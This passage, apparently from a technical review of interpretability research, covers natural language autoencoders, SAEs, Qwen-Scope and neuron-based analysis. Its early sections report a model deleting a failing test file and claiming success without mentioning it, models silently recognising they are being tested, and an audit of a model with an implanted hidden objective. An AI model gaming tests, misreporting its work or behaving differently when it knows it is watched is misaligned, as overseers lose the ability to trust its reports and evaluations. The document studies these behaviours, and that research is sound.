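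This loss does not require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that only they can decode. To guard against this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to the activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gives a variance explained of about 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8, which is high for a few paragraphs of text. These figures are not directly comparable with those for SAEs, because the models and layers differ and the NLA works on activations scaled to length 1.

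To test whether the descriptions match something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse", "house" or something similar. The rest of the description was less reliable. For example, it wrongly described the prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

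### Which tool produced which figure

Most of Anthropic's published rates of hidden awareness come from verbalizers. A model has hidden awareness in this sense if its activations suggest that it recognises a test and its text never mentions one. The table lists the main figures:

| Setting | Rate | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview | 7.6% of replies show awareness, mostly unspoken | Verbalizer, plus a language model that read the replies |
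| Staff coding sessions with Claude Mythos Preview | about 0.3% of replies | Verbalizer |
| Test of destructive actions in coding | 16% | NLA |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems | NLA |
| Conversations on claude.ai whose users had allowed training on them | under 1% | NLA |

The audit figure excludes another 9.4% of replies, in which the signs were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic built a linear probe from the difference between average activations on prompts that mention a test and prompts that do not. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so another tool could give a quite different rate. There is no independent record of what a model recognises, so the best available support is indirect. Awareness shows up much more often in tests than in real use, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it falls when they make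 a test more realistic.

Anthropic again used directions from prompt pairs to suppress awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, but this time it used no SAE latents. Suppressing these directions led to moderately more bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The rate remained below that of Claude Opus 4.6 without steering.

### How the failures of SAEs and text readers differ

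The two methods sometimes gave different results for the same transcript. In one training exercise, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's text referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none for being graded.

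Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a latent. That is plausible, since even the 2024 dictionary of 34 million latents lacked many concepts. But according to the prompt, most of the reward would come from making the tests pass, so a verbalizer that had picked up only the prompt's topic might also produce text about grading.

An SAE's description omits concepts missing from its dictionary, while a verbalizer can invent details, which tend to fit the general topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer given a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. They also found that claims repeated on neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check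 than details about the prompt, which can be compared with its text.

Verbalizers also require more computation than SAEs. A verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, while an SAE needs little more than one matrix multiplication per token. SAE latents are therefore better suited to scanning many transcripts, and verbalizers to examining a few closely. The two can also be combined. When Neuronpedia used a verbalizer for a Gemma model to describe an SAE latent, the label was similar to the one from ordinary automated interpretation.

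Anthropic compared the tools on the 2025 auditing game's model, which has the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. The auditor was an AI agent without access to the training data, and both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general text. This setup removed an advantage that SAEs had in 2025, when they helped people trace odd behaviour back to the invented documents. The agent found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools but no NLA. The result is encouraging for NLAs, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is a weak safeguard, and the test covered only one model with an implanted objective.

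NLAs have also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model gave too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

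### Qwen-Scope: steering and toxic text

The Qwen team at Alibaba used SAEs to work on the same kind of defect. It released its dictionaries with the report, *Qwen-Scope*, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. The dictionaries cover every layer of seven models, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. They have 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 64 times as many in the wider versions for two of the models. Almost none of the latents are dead.

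Two examples illustrate steering. In the first, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the latents by their activity on the answer, found a very active one for Chinese text (6159), and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. In the second, they amplified a latent for classical Chinese (36398), and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. Both are single cases without success rates, and the team did not compare steering with an instruction in the prompt.

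The experiment on toxic text is more systematic. It used 13 languages with about 5,000 labelled texts each, of which 4,000 served to find latents and 1,000 to test them. For each latent $f$, the researchers calculated how much more often it is active on toxic texts:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

A latent counted as active if its value was above zero on any token. The classifier used up to ten latents with the largest differences and labelled a text toxic if any of them was active. It has no weights to train, and anyone can see which latent and which word led to a decision.

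For English, the F1 score was above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the rule flags). Because half of the test texts were toxic, a rule that flags everything would score 0.67. The reported scores are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the test texts. But the layer whose best latent had the largest $\Delta_f$ usually did nearly as well, so one could choose a good layer without the test results.

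Latents found with English texts worked well on Russian and French but much worse on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. When only a tenth of the labelled texts were used to find latents, performance stayed at about 99% of its original level. The researchers present this as a reason to use an SAE instead of training a classifier, but they report no results for a classifier trained on the same texts. A linear probe might need just as few examples, and in the study of 113 datasets SAE probes had no advantage when data was scarce. Even a list of insults would be a useful comparison, since toxic words are often easy to recognise.

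### Measuring the overlap of benchmarks

Developers test models on many benchmarks, and some of the questions are largely redundant. For example, a problem that asks what percentage of a person's thread is blue tests much the same skill as one that asks what percentage of her socks is red. *Qwen-Scope* estimates this redundancy from the latents that are active on the last token of each question.

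Let $N$ be the number of questions, $|F|$ the number of different latents active on at least one of them, and $c_n$ the average share of those latents that a random selection of $n$ questions activates. The redundancy score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, the first two of which activate latents 1 and 2, while the third activates latents 1 and 3. One question covers 2/3 of the latents, two cover 8/9 on average, and all three cover every latent, so the score is $(0.67 + 0.89 + 1)/3 = 0.85$. If each question activated two latents that the others didn't, for six in total, the score would be $(0.33 + 0.67 + 1)/6 = 0.33$.

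The researchers compared this measure with a direct test of how well small random selections of questions preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85, a good result for a method that requires no answers from the models under comparison. But both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, and the researchers give no correlation for size alone. They do note exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy.

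Comparing the latents that two benchmarks activate can also indicate whether they test the same things. Of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% are also active on the harder benchmark MATH, but only 10% of MATH's latents are active on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that a developer who uses MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. However, the two percentages imply that MATH activates about 6.3 times as many latents, and a benchmark that activates more latents will share more of any other benchmark's latents by chance.

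A better test is whether benchmarks with overlapping latents also give models similar scores. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68. It rose to 0.76 after the researchers corrected for models' general ability, which tends to raise scores on every benchmark. They did not try simpler measures of similarity, such as shared vocabulary or text embeddings, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the SAE.

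### Choosing training data with latents

The Qwen team also used latents to decide which safety examples a model still needed. Existing collections of harmful requests and refusals cover common cases well and rare ones poorly. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers took an SAE at layer 30 with about 65,000 latents and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model reads the latents' descriptions and rates how relevant each latent is to safety training.
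2. The researchers run a sample of existing examples through the SAE and list the relevant latents that are never active.
3. Language models write new requests based on the descriptions of these latents, including disguised versions, together with suitable answers.
4. The researchers keep a new example only if it activates the latent it was meant for.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the target latents, far more than the same number of existing examples or of safety examples written without targets. This high coverage is largely a result of selection, because the procedure discards every example that doesn't activate its target latent.

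The effect on the trained model is better evidence. According to *Qwen-Scope*, training with 4,000 existing examples plus 4,000 targeted ones came close to the safety performance of training with 120,000 safety examples. The team used the same number of safety examples when it compared targeted with untargeted ones, so the benefit does not come from having more data. The results were very similar when a different language model wrote the examples. A stricter control would have a language model read the existing examples, without an SAE, and write new ones to fill any gaps it finds. This would show whether the latents find missing cases that a careful reader would overlook.

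### Putting latents into the training objective

The team went further with two faults that are hard to correct through examples alone. To stop models from switching languages unexpectedly, it added a term to the loss in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The term penalises activity in latents for the unwanted language. Steering requires suppressing such latents every time the model runs, whereas fine-tuning with the extra term is meant to change the weights so that this is no longer necessary.

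Reinforcement learning teaches a model to avoid a fault by giving it a low reward when it commits that fault, so training has few chances to correct endless repetition if it occurs only rarely. The researchers therefore steered the model with SAE latents related to repetition, which produced repetitive answers on demand, and used these as negative examples. They used the SAE only to generate the examples, and the reward depended on the text.

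The fine-tuning penalty is riskier because it acts on the latents themselves. A model trained to keep a latent inactive could learn to write less Chinese, or to represent Chinese in a way that the latent does not detect. Developers can only tell these apart by checking how often the output changes language. Language switches are easy to count, but deception would be much harder to measure, and a developer who trained a model against its deception latents could lose the ability to use them for monitoring. Anthropic's screening of Claude Mythos Preview avoids this problem because it used the latents only to choose which transcripts people looked at.

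## 2026: Comparisons with random directions and single neurons

Anthropic and the Qwen team relied on labels for single latents, such as "strategic manipulation" or Chinese text. Researchers usually support such labels, and the SAEs themselves, with a few standard scores. In 2026, several groups tested how much these scores depend on the SAE's training. They compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions were partly random, and also compared SAE latents with the language model's own neurons.

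### What the standard scores measure

The most widely used set of scores comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. These cover interpretability, how cleanly the latents separate concepts, and practical tasks such as removing selected knowledge from a model. Earlier work mostly compared SAEs on what Karvonen and colleagues call proxy metrics, whose practical relevance is unclear.

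Better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse than other designs on the proxies but were substantially better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with SAE size.

However, ranking SAEs against one another does not show how much a good score means. Predicting a latent's activity from its description with 90% accuracy means little if a dictionary with nothing to discover would reach 88%.

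### SAEs for models with random weights

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models.

A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can learn latents that respond to single words and are easy to describe. Bricken and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they shuffled their model's weights.

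Heap and colleagues also found latents in trained models that clearly came from something the model had learned. But the average score does not distinguish those latents from ones that any network would produce.

### Known directions that SAEs missed

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE but left the language model unchanged. Before that, they ran a test on artificial activations with known directions, similar to the one Sharkey and colleagues ran in 2022 at the start of SAE research. The 2022 test used twice as many directions as dimensions. The new one used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is closer to the ratio in the dictionaries researchers use on real models.

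Each artificial activation was

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $c_i$ is a random strength, and $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0. On average, 20 directions were present at a time. The researchers gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set its average number of active latents to 20, so the settings matched the data.

In the simpler version, all directions were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on each activation, which leaves training less room to find another solution.

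In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count a very rare direction as much as a common one. With this spread of frequencies, the most common fraction $q$ of the directions accounts for roughly

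$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all occurrences. If an SAE recovers the most common 8%, it covers about 55% of occurrences, and if it recovers the most common 43%, it covers almost 99%. So TopK may have found nearly everything that matters for a typical activation, while the other designs missed almost half. That would be little comfort to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated and the ones in their data were independent. But their data was unusually crowded, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 present at once produce interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ on any other direction. Dozens of absent directions will then look as strong as one that is present. With 160 directions present in the 2,304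 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the interference would be about 0.26. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the simpler version could be solved, but the failure rates may not carry over to language models.

The researchers also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. The last column gives the mean max cosine similarity, the measure from 2022 that equals 1 when every true direction has an exact match:

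| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Match with true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77% | 0.31 |
| TopK | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 89% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84% | 0.38 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain about the same share of the variance, but TopK's directions are much closer to the true ones. How well an SAE reconstructs its input is therefore a poor guide to how well it recovers the true directions, even on data with correlated features. Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although they did best at separating concepts on *SAEBench*.

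### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues relied on a comparison. They trained ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and alongside them three versions in which training could not freely change one part:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions that latents write are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only what the latents read.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the directions that latents read are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts their thresholds and what they write.
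- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions that latents write start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

All versions saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
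|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes classify texts by properties such as profession, language or sentiment, and random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, called RAVEL, copies some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

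To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which of 100 texts activated each latent (half of the texts did). It was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 70%.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They report scores of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline did that well on all three measures.

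### How random the baselines were

The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which supplies the most striking results, is far from random. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to it can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can choose $u$ freely, and it could well choose a feature of the language model. Since a random $r$ is almost at right angles to any given feature, the latent's direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

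That is much more than would be expected by chance. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a feature lying close to any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough for an edit to work.

They also tried stricter limits. The table adds the Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start, which corresponds to a limit of 1:

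| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fixed) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing gets worse as the learned part of the direction shrinks. The first declines are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the drop to 0.56 is not. Much of the direction's effect on editing therefore seems to come from the learned part.

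Probing results hardly change because a probe on latent values depends on when the latents are active. The encoder determines this, and it was trained in every row of this table. The same is true of the interpretability score. Keeping the decoder fixed therefore cannot show whether learned detectors are better than random ones.

Only the Frozen Encoder tests that, and the trained SAE scored clearly higher on the single-latent probe, 0.72 against 0.64. Random detectors still score well above guessing. The probe uses labels to pick the best latent out of tens of thousands, and among so many, some will match the labels by luck.

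In the results with four kinds of SAE, the researchers drew the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution that matched the spread of real activations, so more of them pointed where activations vary most. When they sampled evenly across all directions instead, the variance explained fell from 57% to 43%.

Editing scores should be compared with about 0.5, the score expected from an edit that does nothing, since such an edit never changes the intended fact and always leaves the others alone. One of the baselines for Llama scored 0.485 on editing even though its training had failed, with none of the variance explained and probes no better than guessing. The trained SAEs for that layer scored 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a useless one there. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the Frozen Encoder 0.14 above and the Frozen Decoder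 0.05 above.

Trained SAEs were significantly better than baselines at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at single-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small for the test to detect.

Training improves an SAE on most measures, but by less than the usual scores suggest. An interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence if an SAE with mostly random decoder directions gets 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines with every new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure. This is practical because each SAE takes about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

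The paper goes too far in concluding that TopK's good recovery was an artefact of the artificial data. It bases this on the results for real activations, where the baselines for TopK also scored close to the trained SAE. But if these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true directions, they don't establish that TopK failed to find them.

### Circuits of neurons

Neurons are an alternative that takes even less computation, because the language model already has them. They had seemed a poor alternative in 2024, because the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from neurons were many times larger than those they built from latents.

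In January 2026, Arora and colleagues revisited this comparison with two changes to the procedure. They found circuits of MLP neurons that were as sparse as circuits of SAE latents and explained the model's behaviour equally well. Much of the earlier gap was therefore due to how researchers had searched for the neurons. Arora and colleagues also built a complete pipeline for tracing circuits in this way.

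Neurons have practical advantages over SAE latents. Using them requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error. They are also the same for everyone who studies a given model, whereas two SAE training runs can yield different latents. But MLP neurons cover only part of a model. They do not explain what the attention heads do, and the residual stream, on which most public SAEs were trained, has no neurons.

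A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. If each of its neurons responds to several unrelated things, a researcher may know which neurons produce an answer without understanding how they do so.

### A case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons and now works at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are readable. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. He calls it a working hypothesis.

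Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which he and others had found the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Looking at the images again, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. These further cases support his description, because it is easy to find a word that covers two things after the fact but harder to find one that also predicts new cases.

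Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that first led researchers to propose superposition in real networks. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 is still hard to interpret, and he blames the model's architecture. When he trained a version with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then varied the size by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in smaller models stood for broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, one would expect smaller models to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

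He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition, meaning that a neuron starts with one pattern and spreads to related ones, which may no longer resemble the first. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, according to a passage from the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Once decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

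### Comparing 90% with 1.7%

For language models, the essay relies on audits in which researchers examined samples of neurons with the help of newer AI tools. The figures are much higher than in 2023:

| Audit | Model | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, out of 500 | about 70% |
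| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The second row comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, so the whole difference between them must come from the tools and the definition of interpretability. The 2023 test was how well a language model could predict a neuron's activity from a short description, while the 2026 test was whether what the neuron does can be described as one main job. A neuron can pass the second test and still be hard to predict from a short description. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that neurons have become 50 times as interpretable, and Mowshowitz makes the same objection.

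The Qwen figure also counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron in Qwen can take large positive or large negative values, and the audit treats each side as a separate pole. If a neuron responds to one thing on the positive side and an unrelated thing on the negative side, the audit would count two poles that each respond to one thing, although the neuron could equally be said to respond to two things.

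Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too seriously. They depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one examines. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages also depend on judgments such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

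### Replies to the essay

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but, as IBTimes UK quotes him, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The objection is fair unless someone has fixed the definition in advance, because almost any neuron could count as having a single meaning if the idea of what is related is broad enough.

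According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that even if researchers can describe some of what each neuron does, they cannot be sure they have found everything, and that neurons that are harmless by themselves might produce something dangerous in combination.

Harsher critics included Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both views appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not strictly contradict each other, since one can know what most parts of a model respond to and still understand very little of how they work together.

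OpenAI employees gave the essay some of its warmest praise, and one thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, were less enthusiastic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, which is a reason to give the technical work more weight than the reactions.

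### Further tests on neurons

That technical work followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts). They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and judge a neuron more by its role in circuits than by whether the texts that activate it look alike.

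Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. But the alternative passages were random text, which makes this kind of test easy. In a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues, the Soft-Frozen Decoder reached 88%.

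Two other results are more convincing. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best such replacement could have repaired. In the other, texts written from the descriptions activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, so the descriptions capture something about the neuron beyond the examples they came from.

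In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) soon tested how general the sparsity result is by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but both values are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. Because larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token still rises, by a factor of about 20 in Gemma 3. Explaining a single prediction therefore requires covering more neurons in a larger model, even if each is easier to describe.

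Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme also supported interpreting single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" on both a prompt about password-cracking software, where the name belongs to the program John the Ripper, and a prompt about the Gospels, where it belongs to the evangelist. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by the texts that activate it. Its existing automatic description covers only those texts and does not mention John.

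In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This figure excludes neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, although they would be polysemantic in the usual sense. The John neuron also shows how much the result depends on the definition, because the two Johns share only a name.

Together, these studies weaken the original argument for SAEs, which was that neurons mix too many concepts to study directly. They do not yet show that neurons are the better choice. To show that, researchers would have to describe the neurons and latents of the same model with the same tools and effort. Latents did much better than neurons in the 2023 comparisons, but those comparisons used the weaker tools of the time for both.

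### Four claims and the evidence they need

Some of these disagreements arise because people test different claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four: that an SAE has recovered the true directions (recovery), that a description of a latent is right (meaning), that the language model itself uses the latent in the way proposed (mechanism), and that the latent helps with some task (usefulness). They illustrate the difference with sentiment. A latent may predict whether a text is positive, or make the model write more positively, without being what the model relies on when it judges sentiment. The following table condenses their standards:

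| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Good reconstruction | A match with directions known in advance, which is possible only on artificial data |
| Meaning | A label based on selected examples | Correct predictions on new texts, including near misses, and a description that does not fit similar latents equally well |
| Mechanism | Latents that are active together, or a change in behaviour without controls | Tests with changed inputs, controls for reconstruction error, and checks for other routes to the same answer |
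| Usefulness | A few successful examples | Better results than other methods with the same labels and equally careful tuning, including a check for side effects |

By these standards, the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues tests recovery. Their interpretability score tests meaning, but only weakly, because random texts rarely resemble the texts that activate a latent. A latent for legal citations, for instance, should also be tested on academic citations and on legal texts without citations. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention another check, by McCann, which tests whether a description also fits unrelated latents. The description "words in formal texts" might predict the activity of one latent quite well, but also predict that of a hundred others.

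The appropriate near misses depend on the label. A latent labeled "past tense" should stay active when one past-tense verb replaces another, but a latent for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced.

Usefulness similarly depends on the task. Kim and colleagues removed the components associated with a text's language from multilingual embeddings, because a search engine should find relevant documents in any language. But getting a chatbot to answer in Japanese requires strengthening the same kind of information.
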